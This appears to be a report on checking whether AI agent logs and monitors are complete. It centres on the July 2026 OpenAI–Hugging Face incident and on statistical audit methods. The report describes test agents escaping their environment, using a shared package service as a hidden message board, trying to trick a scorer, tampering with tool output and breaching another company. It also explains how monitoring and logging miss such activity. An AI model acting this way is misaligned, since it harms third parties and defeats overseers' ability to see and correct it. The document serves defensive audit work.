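A monitor that reads one session at a time can easily miss data passed between sessions through a shared service, because each session may look harmless by itself. Someone has to match the write in one session to the read in another, and the service's own access log is usually the best place to do that. Shah and Kathrotia propose detailed records for each point at which data enters or leaves an agent's context, but they list unlogged side channels as an open problem. Their records come from the harness, so they omit any route the harness doesn't observe.

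A reviewer can ask for a list of every service that more than one agent can both write to and read from, with the access log for each. Listing these services is easier than listing every pair of agents that could communicate. Forty agents that share one folder form 780 pairs, but the reviewer needs only the folder's log. The list should also include any agent's persistent memory, even if no other agent uses it, because it carries text from one session to the next. The reviewer should also ask whether a person or monitor compares activity across sessions.

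### Records lost after the action

An overloaded logging system can lose records even when nobody tampers with the log. The system holds new events in temporary storage until it can write them to disk, and it may drop some if they arrive too quickly. Losses are most likely when agents are unusually active, which may be when something has gone wrong. Shah and Kathrotia list log flooding as an open problem. A reviewer should ask whether the system counts dropped events and how many it dropped during the busiest hour of the period.

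A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks the harness may replace older messages with a summary, a step known as compaction. This erases the original messages unless the harness keeps the full history elsewhere. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, compaction preserved on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set.

Compacting an agent's transcript into a summary can hide a violation from a monitor as well as cause one. Suppose a user tells an agent not to contact clients, the summary omits this instruction, and the agent later emails a client. To a monitor that reads only the compacted transcript, the email looks ordinary. The reviewer therefore needs the full history, or at least confirmation that the monitor receives it.

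A transcript can also omit part of what influenced the agent. When a harness abandons a line of work and deletes those messages, the model server may keep intermediate calculations based on them. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of 63 such cases. In 25 of them, the leftover calculations changed a protected decision even though the request no longer contained the deleted text. They expect the problem mainly in servers that keep a session's state between turns. They propose logging every transfer of information between the agent's context, history, memory and environment. In their test on 240 runs with planted faults, these records revealed violations that logs of tool calls alone did not show. Faults that arise in practice may be harder to detect than planted ones.

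The last common cause is retention, or how long a firm keeps its records. Storage costs money, and logs may contain personal data the firm has good reason to delete. But a record that expires before anyone notices a problem can't help investigate it. rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping customer data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because some attacks become visible only across many requests. If the evaluation transcripts had expired after 30 days, the record of the April incident would have been gone long before the July review. A 30-day limit on the contractor chats would have preserved only about the last of the eleven months. A useful check is to compare each log's retention period with the longest time the firm has taken to discover a failure.

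### Safeguards switched off for a test

Testers sometimes need to remove a safeguard to measure what a model can do. If a model refuses every request to attack a computer, an evaluation can't show whether it could carry out the attack. Anthropic's models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards during the evaluation incidents.

Removing a block makes monitoring more important, because fewer other defences remain. Such removals also tend to happen where problems are most likely. Anthropic notes that cyber evaluations reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. The company found that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, so little else kept the model off the internet when that configuration was wrong.

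A switch can also do more than the tester intends. In the contractor case, one switch controlled both the blocking and the record of flags. A setting may also stay in place after the test ends, and other people may then use it without knowing. A reviewer should ask for a list of all current exemptions, including who approved each one, when it expires and what it turns off. For at least one exemption, the reviewer should see log entries from a period when the block was off, to confirm that recording continued.

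### How Anthropic widened its monitoring

Anthropic's February report described its automated offline monitoring as covering Claude Code use. By mid-July, according to the passages that thezvi quotes, the monitoring had expanded to most internal users and several kinds of agent software, though for much of the traffic it checked only a sample. It excluded some uses other than coding, most of which Anthropic still logged. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring.

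On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had expanded offline monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". It had also built a classifier for evaluations that looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape the test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic put a modified version into its higher-risk training environments, some of which remained paused until staff could review them or a newer classifier was ready. It asked outside organizations to continuously monitor the reasoning, actions and network activity of any pre-release Anthropic models they test with reduced cyber safeguards.

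These changes address the surface that the July incidents exposed. They address exemptions less completely, because Anthropic was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Its longer-term goal, "eyes on everything", is to keep central logs of all critical AI development activity and use AI to analyze them.

The word "most" is difficult to test because Anthropic gave no percentage or unit in the announcement and did not list the forms of use that remain unmonitored. It also did not say whether monitoring now covers every employee and all use of the sensitive clusters, where the unmonitored agents had deleted jobs. A reviewer with access to the company should ask about those clusters first, because the August report had already identified them as incompletely covered.

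## What did the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident show about coverage?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had records of much of what the agents did, and people there had noticed related behavior in May, June and early July. But OpenAI did not connect its agents to the breach until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut off their access.

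### A research environment with fewer safeguards

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a research environment that gave each training or evaluation run its own container, an isolated workspace with tools such as a command shell. Separate controls limited what the container could reach on the network. OpenAI ran an internal copy of Artifactory, a package service, so that agents could install software without contacting public sites. Many runs shared a login to this service, which makes it harder to tell from the service's log which agent did what.

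The July runs used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. For these runs, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that its products use to block high-risk cyber requests. The agents also ran without the products' standard instructions and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. Most of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The others used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers.

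OpenAI's transcript monitoring was also weaker here. The company says its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on internal coding use of its frontier models rather than research workloads. It doesn't say how much research traffic the monitoring covered, if any. In March, OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and that could have remained true throughout the incident.

Security tools monitored the research network for signs such as network scans and unusual account use, and they produced several alerts. But they didn't monitor the agents' reasoning.

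### The signals from April to July

The table below sets out the signals that OpenAI later identified, and where the chain from recording to response broke.

| Date | Signal | Response | Weak link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April to late May | Agents write files, then messages, to the package service | None reported | Monitoring |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees message-board activity and disallowed internet access | None reported | Acting |
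| 27 June | A security tool flags a scan of the research network | Staff trace it to an evaluation and advise that the run need not stop | Acting |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of the package service | Staff rebuild the service; evaluations resume on 7 July | Acting, in part |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet, start a new board and breach Hugging Face | None reported | Monitoring |
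| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by unidentified AI agents | OpenAI asks whether the attack affected its own data | Reading |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual account activity | OpenAI starts stopping the runs five and a half hours later | Acting, more slowly than the agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored | The two companies compare evidence and OpenAI identifies its agents | None, but nine days after the breach began |

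The message board began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run couldn't reach a file it needed and left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. The activity was being recorded, since OpenAI could later date the first file an agent wrote to the service to 20 April. But OpenAI reports no flag on any of this activity before late May.

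OpenAI doesn't say how the internal team noticed the board around 26 May, or whom it told. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand why agents' messages to each other mattered. The internal team had seen the evidence, but the people who could stop the runs had not acted on it.

The delay gave the behavior time to spread during training. The research model behind most of the July breach trained while agents were using the board. OpenAI later reviewed transcripts from one of that model's training runs and found that serious unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply over the run. OpenAI says training reinforced the use of improvised channels. It already had the transcripts that showed this, so the failure was again in monitoring.

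The alert of 27 June is the clearest failure to act. A day earlier, agents had gained administrator access to the package service. The security tool detected the scan, and responders linked it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the service as a message board and a route into the network. Recording, monitoring and reading had all worked, but on-call staff then advised that the run didn't need to be stopped, and the agents kept their access for another week.

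The 5 July alert came after the agents' heavy traffic had knocked the package service offline, so agents generating less traffic might not have triggered it. This time staff took the service down, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared login from new runs and reported the flaw to the software's developer. They had fixed the compromised service, but the agents still had a reason to misuse it. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, and had a new message board running later that day.

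The breach began at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when a Hugging Face server disclosed internal information to an agent. Over the next two days, agents copied credentials, private data and source code. OpenAI reports no alert between 5 and 19 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes apparently running on software built for agentic security research. In hindsight, this closely resembles the evaluations that OpenAI had restarted nine days earlier. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure as a customer worried about its own data. It held records that could have identified who was responsible, but nobody had yet connected them to the disclosure.

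The alert of 19 July concerned agents in a separate run that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face breach, so the alert is weak evidence that OpenAI's tools would have detected an attack on another company. The response was also slow compared with the agents. Between the alert at 12:03 UTC and the first efforts to stop the runs at 17:37, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool's sensors.

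OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to replace the stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response and had found the network name of OpenAI's package service in its evidence. Willison gives the same account in a timeline based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Neither company had identified the source of the attack until they compared records.

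### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI then gave three outside researchers access to some of the records. Two were from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. The third was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and worked under contract to METR. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. According to Platformer, OpenAI was not obliged to make so much detail public.

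METR's 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), relies mainly on a copy of about 1.2 million entries from the main message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts with full reasoning. The researchers assembled the message board entries into more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.

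OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the main board and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents mostly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they could work. A reviewer choosing which transcripts to read could therefore start with long runs on tasks that no model has solved.

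A selected set of records can also be misleading. OpenAI first gave the researchers about 285 transcripts that it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this set, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and METR could trace only three of those to a transcript it had. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

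OpenAI then ran a simple search for any agent that had touched the main board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. METR repeated its test with 100 new messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely agent, or an agent's script, behind six more. METR concluded that the agents in its set had produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it, because some ended early or lost material when a container reset. With one of the 100 messages untraced, the true share of messages from missing agents could be as high as 4.7%, at 95% confidence.

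This result applies only to the main board. Agents also communicated through other parts of the package service and through outside sites. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, METR's Ajeya Cotra writes that the board the team studied wasn't the first these agents had set up. An agent that used only other channels would be missing from both the board and the search that selected the transcripts.

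METR also found that agents had altered the recorded output of tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. These statements are hard to reconcile, since METR was reading what it understood to be the real transcripts, but they may be compatible if OpenAI means that no agent changed an entry after the harness had stored it. METR found no successful change of that kind, but couldn't rule one out.

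METR lists several other limits:

- The researchers could request records but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the systems that held it, so agents could have edited or deleted messages on the 19th.
- The volume of text forced the researchers to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time.
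- OpenAI could remove non-public information, and it allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

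The most important limit of METR's work, for a claim about monitoring, is its scope. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and the events of 19 July. METR's work is good evidence of what the agents did, but it doesn't establish which runs OpenAI monitored or why staff let the June run continue. The public has only OpenAI's account of those points.

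### The record from Hugging Face

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help from OpenAI. Its systems use a language model to sort security events, and a combination of signals revealed the compromise. The attackers had moved through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face apparently had a delay of its own, since it later said it had improved its alerts to page someone within minutes of a serious signal on any day of the week.

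On 27 July Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its interactive companion, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), counts 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters between 9 and 13 July. The count includes only actions Hugging Face could recover, so the true total may be higher. Fortune (2026) reports that most of these recorded actions failed, so a log that kept only successful changes would have lost most of this evidence.

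Hugging Face reconstructed the attack independently of OpenAI, but the agents may have been able to alter some of the records it used. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes a passage saying that Hugging Face rebuilt the actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. OpenAI says its agents had full control of an outside sandbox that they used in the attack. If the logs came from that sandbox, the agents could in principle have changed them. The security events from Hugging Face's own systems are stronger evidence because the agents had less control there, although they did gain administrator access to parts of those systems.

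The two companies' records broadly agree on timing but differ on the start. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives 7,677 actions for 11 July, or 44% of the total, and METR found that message-board activity peaked on the same day. Hugging Face's first recovered action is from 02:28 UTC on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the first code its agents ran in the outside sandbox to 08:30. The six-hour gap may only reflect different definitions of the first action, but a reviewer with both records could find out whether OpenAI's is missing something.

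Each record also contains information that the other lacks. On 16 July Hugging Face could describe what the attacker had done to its systems but could not identify the model responsible. OpenAI's transcripts contained the agents' identities and reasoning. The counts can't be combined into a coverage rate, because Hugging Face counted actions and METR counted messages. To measure how much of the attack OpenAI had recorded, a reviewer would need to sample the actions Hugging Face recorded and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. METR's test instead started from the message board, which was on OpenAI's own systems.

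Both investigations also had trouble using AI models, and other reviewers should expect the same. Commercial models refused to process Hugging Face's attack logs, so the company used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. METR had a similar problem until OpenAI gave it access without the cyber classifiers.

### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluation runs for its frontier models. It says its current system, if it had been running at the time, would have paged the security team "more than a day before" the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's report gives no test results to support this claim. METR didn't see the report before publication, and checking OpenAI's claims was outside METR's scope.

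A monitor would quite likely have flagged something, because the agents often stated plainly that they were breaking the rules. One reasoned that an attack on outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope" but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A monitor would also have had many chances, since 53 agents posted on the main board within three hours of the board's first message. If it had a 10% chance of flagging each agent, independently, the chance of at least one flag would be 1 − 0.9⁵³, or 99.6%. At 1% each, it would be 41%. The true chance could be lower, because the agents mostly ran on the same model and wrote in the same shorthand, so a monitor that misread one might misread them all.

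The timing is less certain because OpenAI doesn't say which event would have triggered the page or which moment it counts as the breach. The table uses times from OpenAI's own chronology.

| Possible trigger | Hours before a server disclosed internal information | Hours before an agent ran a command on a server |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet, 8 July 00:06 UTC | 77 | 88 |
| First message after the rebuild, 8 July 16:01 | 61 | 72 |
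| An agent shares exposed Hugging Face credentials, 10 July 09:41 | 19 | 30 |

The claim is clearly true if the monitor would have detected either of the events on 8 July. If the monitor would have paged staff only once agents were sharing credentials, whether the claim is true depends on which moment counts as the breach.

It also depends on the monitor reading transcripts while agents were still working. Many of the agents on the board, including the most important coordinators of the attack, ran until about 01:30 on 12 July, nearly 21 hours after the first disclosure. A monitor that waited for those sessions to end would have been too late. Checking this requires knowing when each action happened, but the transcripts METR received did not include those times. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them within the time and computing power available, so METR estimated them.

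OpenAI says its reviews of past transcripts have become better at finding the kinds of behavior seen in this incident. If it also used those transcripts to adjust the monitor, testing the monitor on them would overstate how well it would catch a new kind of misbehavior.

A reviewer could confirm the claim with five pieces of evidence:

- a fixed copy of the monitor, including its instructions and its threshold for paging staff
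- a replay of all the ExploitGym transcripts from 7 July onwards, including those of agents that never joined the board, with the text arriving in its original order
- the time at which each page would have gone out, including any processing delay
- the number of pages the same settings produce in an ordinary week, since staff who receive hundreds may ignore the important one
- results on incidents that OpenAI did not use to adjust the monitor, preferably from a test that someone else ran

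Even a successful replay would show only that staff would have received a warning. Staff investigated the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the breach, found the message board and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they can't quickly rule out a real problem. Whether an earlier warning would have prevented the breach depends largely on whether staff would have followed that rule.

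## How can a reviewer test whether the log is complete?

METR discovered that its first set of transcripts was incomplete by sampling messages from the agents' message board and looking for the agent that wrote each one. Reading the transcripts more carefully would not have revealed the gap, because nothing in one transcript shows that another is missing. A reviewer of any agent log likewise needs evidence from outside the log to check that it is complete.

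### Why a log can't prove its own completeness

Zhao proves this in a simplified model. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It may leave out actions, but it never records one it didn't take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter or forge those records. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including the records left behind. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

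Suppose a policy requires a person to approve every email. In one case, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with approval. In another, it also sends *c* without approval. The agent's log lists only *a* and *b* in both cases, so a reviewer who reads only that log has to give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

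The same reasoning applies to any log that only the audited party writes. For any case in which the claim is true, there is another with the same log in which the agent also took one unlogged action that broke the policy, making the claim false. A sound rule can therefore never return "supported" on the basis of such a log. Signing or chaining the entries doesn't help, because the missing action has no entry. The proof requires only that an omission is possible, and a crash or a full disk can cause one without anyone being dishonest.

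A reviewer needs much less evidence to refute the claim than to support it. If the gateway recorded even one email that has no match in a complete approval log, the claim must be false. Supporting the claim requires independent records in which any violation would have appeared, so a firm that has logged everything may still be unable to prove it.

A self-reported log can be good evidence of the actions it contains, especially those its writer had a reason to hide. METR learned a great deal about the July attack from transcripts that OpenAI's own software had written. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) therefore goes too far when it calls an audit built on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". The proof shows only that a reviewer cannot conclude that there was no violation because the log contains none.

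### How realistic are the premises?

Agents and harnesses can invent log entries, although the model assumes they don't. Dai and colleagues modified a harness so that it wrote sentences the language model had never produced. The main result still holds, because a log that may contain false entries is even weaker evidence. But the possibility of invented entries weakens any contradiction that relies on the agent's own entry to show who acted, so the independent record has to identify the sender.

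A second record can also stop being independent partway through a period. This happened to the message board in the OpenAI incident when agents gained administrator access to the service that held it. A reviewer should ask which accounts could change the second record on each date, and whether an agent could have gained access to one of them.

The hardest condition to meet is a gateway that no action can bypass. The proof shows what support requires without assuming that such a gateway exists, and Zhao notes that support isn't justified without something more, such as an unavoidable gateway. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a gateway for agents on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The gateway sits between the agents and their tool servers and logs every call and the decision to allow or refuse it. Sending model requests through it is optional.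 A command that the harness runs in its own shell isn't a call to a tool server, so the gateway's log could omit it.

An action that bypasses the gateway does not appear in its records. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for connecting an agent's security controls, includes a test in which a second route bypasses the gateway and produces the same effect as the normal route. The effect occurs, yet every receipt on the normal route remains correct. To prevent this, the operator must list every type of effect that needs protection and route every interface that can produce such an effect through the gateway.

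Dai and colleagues came close to building an unavoidable gateway in a sandbox. They confined 84 runs to a network whose only exit was a logging proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded. But the tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and no run involved a deliberate attempt to escape. OpenAI's agents reached the internet despite network controls around its research environment.

The condition is realistic for only some types of action. A firm can plausibly make one gateway the only exit for email, and a reviewer can check this by trying to send a harmless message another way. But no single gateway handles every file deletion, database query and web request. Zhao recommends naming a second writer for each class of consequential action. A claim about "every action" then becomes several narrower claims, some much better supported than others.

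### Counting what the log should contain

The reviewer first needs a list of agents and sessions from a source other than the log, such as access keys, the model servers' request records or computing bills.

| Source | Comparison with the log | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and accounts that can call a model or use a tool | The last use of each key against the latest logged session | Separate agents that share one key |
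| Request records of the model servers | Model calls for each key against calls in the transcripts | Actions that a program takes after its last model call; models that run elsewhere |
| Bills for computing time | Machine-hours for each project against its logged sessions | Brief or cheap actions; what the machine was doing |

Suppose 140 keys could call a company's models in March, and the log contains sessions for 128 of them. The model servers show no requests from nine of the other twelve keys and 6,000 requests from the remaining three. None of those 6,000 requests are in the log, so the reviewer can ask the owners of the three keys what was running.

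For keys that appear in the log, the reviewer can compare the number of model calls recorded at the server with the number in the transcripts. Small differences may have an innocent cause, such as the harness retrying a request after a network error. A key with 10,000 calls at the server and 4,000 in the transcripts needs an explanation. Bills are less detailed, but they can show that a cluster ran over a weekend for which the log contains no sessions.

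A firm that buys access to a model may be able to get the request records from its provider. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from 84 runs, and every copy matched their own outside record byte for byte. The provider's copies are especially useful because the firm can't change them. A developer that serves its own models has no outside provider, so the reviewer depends on the separation between the team that runs the servers and the team that runs the agents.

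Records of model calls can confirm what the model received and requested, but not what happened as a result. In another test, Dai and colleagues had a harness report a failed software test as a pass, both to the model and in the harness's own record. The record of model calls contained the same false result. A separate record of the processes that ran exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. To check claims about effects, the reviewer therefore also needs a record made where the effect occurs.

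### Matching two records in both directions

In one part of Zhao's invented email example, an agent's log lists three external emails with attachments, and its signatures are valid. The mail gateway recorded four such emails from the agent's account. All three log entries match a delivery, but one delivery has no log entry, so a reviewer finds the problem only by starting from the gateway's records and looking for each delivery in the log.

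The fourth email doesn't yet prove that the log is incomplete. The agent may have sent it by a route that the harness doesn't log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The reviewer can't tell whether the log missed an agent's email until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent it. A firm can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving every agent an account that no person uses.

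The reviewer has to match individual log entries to the gateway's deliveries, since equal totals can hide two errors. If the log has four entries and the gateway has four deliveries, one entry may be false and one delivery may be missing from the log. Shared identifiers make the matching much easier. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the OpenClaw agent, found that the agent's log entries for tool calls carry one identifier for the run and another for the call. It also found that some scheduled jobs write to separate session files, and that sub-agents can too. A reviewer should collect all these files before treating an unmatched action as a gap in the log.

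The comparison should also cover the arguments of each call. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes three programs that record an agent's calls to MCP servers, its shell commands and its changes to files. After each session, a script compares these records with the agent's own account in both directions, including the tool names and inputs. The paper describes an agent that reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn. That entry would have passed a check of tool names alone.

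The agent can read these three records but not change them. But whoever builds the agent's container also installs the recording programs, so the records may not be independent of the team. Vispute and Kadam were still testing the wider system on different kinds of work, so their design is better evidence of what a reviewer can compare than of how many gaps the comparison finds.

Dai and colleagues provide better evidence of accuracy. They removed, changed or added one item in each of 66 records and compared the results with a ledger they kept outside the harness. They fixed the matching rules before the runs, and the comparison detected 64 of the 66 alterations. The check for entries with no counterpart in the ledger flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. In a related experiment, a language model that read records without the ledger detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged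 5% of the unaltered records.

In the researchers' earlier attempt, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 clean records when it used only the exceptions they had named in advance. Most of these flags had the same harmless cause. The harness never sends a run's final tool output back to the model, so the model traffic didn't include it. After the researchers added more exceptions, the comparison flagged only one clean record.

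A reviewer should expect similar mismatches in a company's logs and use a small trial set to decide which ones to accept as exceptions. The list of exceptions should be final before the reviewer examines the records for the actual test. Otherwise, the operator can hide a real gap by adding an exception for it.

### Missing numbers and silent hours

Some checks need only the log and knowledge of how it works. If the logging system gives each entry the next number in a sequence, a jump from 4,117 to 4,120 means two entries are missing. The reviewer should find out which component assigns the numbers. If the harness assigns them when it writes an entry, an action it never tried to log leaves no gap. Numbers assigned earlier, such as when a request reaches the gateway, can reveal some of these unlogged actions.

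Checking for gaps in the numbering won't reveal entries missing from the end of a log. A log that stops at entry 4,117 has no gap, even if 200 more entries should follow. A closing entry with the total number of events can help, as can a count kept by another system. Similarly, if the log of an agent's run has no approval stage, it could mean that nobody asked for approval, or that someone did and the harness failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each stage may be needed to tell these cases apart.

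A heartbeat is an entry that the logging system writes at regular intervals, even when there is nothing to report, so a reviewer can tell a quiet hour from an hour in which logging failed. CloudTrail, Amazon's service for recording activity in a cloud account, has a similar feature. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, once a customer turns on validation, the service delivers a signed digest file every hour listing that hour's log files. It delivers a digest even when there was no activity, according to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*.

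At one digest per hour, a 31-day month should have 744 digests. If the reviewer finds 741, three hours need an explanation. In the first digest of a new series, the fields that describe the previous digest are empty. If such a digest appears in the middle of the month, someone restarted logging or validation, and the reviewer should ask what happened while it was off. If only validation was off, the activity logs may still be intact.

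The interval between heartbeats sets the shortest outage that the reviewer can reliably detect. A 99.9% claim allows a 45-minute outage in a month, which could fall between two hourly heartbeats. A heartbeat every minute would reveal it. Each surface also needs its own heartbeat, because the central log's heartbeats will continue even if nobody has connected an engineer's script to it.

### Performing test actions

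A reviewer can also carry out harmless actions and see whether they appear in the log. The reviewer's own list then serves as the independent record, so this works even where no gateway exists. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the surfaces from the keys, request records and bills, including any that the firm didn't list as monitored.
2. Write down each planned action and the log entry that it should produce.
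3. Run the actions through the agent. They might create a file in an empty folder, email an address that the reviewer controls, or fetch a page from the reviewer's own web server. Put a different random label in the arguments of each one.
4. Confirm that each action took effect, for example by checking the web server's log.
5. Search the agent log for the labels once the firm's stated delay has passed.

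The labels help the reviewer find the entries and let staff recognize the tests afterwards. Someone with authority to stop the exercise should know about it in advance, but the team that runs the logging shouldn't know the labels or times.

The tests should include situations in which records are most likely to go missing, such as several tool calls in one reply, a sub-agent acting for its parent, a job that continues after the session closes, and the busiest hour of the day. A test from an employee account on Anthropic's sensitive cluster, for instance, could have revealed the missing logs before a sub-agent deleted other people's jobs.

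Finding the label isn't quite enough. The entry should also contain the details that the reviewer wrote down beforehand, such as an email's recipient.

One confirmed action with no entry contradicts the claim that every action is logged. Interpreting a test with no misses takes more care.

### How much sixty clean tests can show

Drug researchers have a similar problem when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, because the drug may still cause it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the "rule of three" for samples larger than 30: if none of *n* patients had the side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*.

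The rule follows from a short calculation. If a log misses a share *p* of actions, the chance that it records all *n* independent test actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

With 60 clean tests, the upper limit on the miss rate is 5%, so the log could still be missing one action in twenty. To support a claim that the log captures 99.9% of actions, the reviewer would need about 3,000 clean tests. That is feasible only if a script performs them, without a person having to arrange each one.

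The calculation assumes that the reviewer drew the tests at random from the actions the claim covers. Sixty emails sent from the same machine are not a random sample. Logging gaps often affect a whole route, so if the first email appears in the log, the next 59 probably will too. These tests provide little information about other machines and none about database queries. The reviewer can get closer to a random sample by drawing requests from the model servers' records and running harmless versions of them on the same surfaces.

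*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that researchers can also apply the rule to subgroups. If the reviewer splits the 60 tests equally among four surfaces, each surface gets 15, which is too few for the 3/*n* shortcut. The exact formula gives an upper limit of 18% for each surface. The 5% limit still applies to the four together if they carry equal amounts of traffic. If one surface carries the most dangerous work, the reviewer should give it more tests.

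Harmless test actions are better for checking logging than monitoring, because a log usually records a command whatever its purpose, while a monitor has to judge whether the command is harmful. But these tests mainly measure ordinary logging failures. If an agent could alter its records and recognized the test labels, it could leave the test entries alone and remove others.

### Estimating what both records missed

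Two-way matching shows which actions are missing from one record or the other, but it can't directly show how many are missing from both. Epidemiologists use capture-recapture to estimate this kind of number. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, for example, used official and church records to estimate how many deaths neither source had recorded.

Suppose an agent log contains 900 external requests for one month, the gateway log contains 950, and 870 appear in both. Then 30 appear only in the agent log and 80 only at the gateway, which makes 980 known requests. If the two records miss requests independently, the estimated number missing from both is

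30 × 80 / 870 ≈ 3.

The estimated total is about 983, and the agent log's coverage is 900 / 983, or about 92%.

The same coverage figure, 92%, is the share of the gateway's requests that also appear in the agent log (870 of 950). The reviewer has observed the log's coverage only for requests that the gateway caught, so the figure is right only if the log recorded the same share of the requests that the gateway missed.

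The formula that *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses for two sources gives a 95% interval of about 979 to 986 for the total. This narrow interval accounts for chance but not for the error that results from wrongly assuming the two sources are independent.

If local scripts made another 200 requests that reached neither the harness nor the gateway, the counts of 900, 950 and 870 would not change, and the estimate would still be 983. The true total would be about 1,183, so the log's coverage would be 76%. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* describes the same bias in disease reporting. When cases on one list are more likely than other cases to be on the second list, the estimated total is too small and reporting looks more complete than it is. Agent records are likely to have this problem, because an engineer who improvises a setup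 may bypass both the standard harness and the gateway.

Matching errors bias the result in the opposite direction. If differences between the two clocks cause the reviewer to miss 50 true matches, the overlap falls from 870 to 820, the estimated total rises to 1,043, and the log's coverage appears to be 86%. Including requests that were never meant to pass through the gateway can have a similar effect, so the reviewer should first limit both lists to requests that both records could have contained.

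Two records alone can't show whether their omissions are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that testing this requires at least one more source, and strongly recommends using three or more. For agents, the third could be a host log from a tool such as the one Zheng and colleagues built, which needs no changes to the agent's software. The three records must also be separate in practice. In Bohol, two of the official sources depended so heavily on each other that the researchers combined them into one. A reviewer should likewise combine a transcript with any other log that the harness writes.

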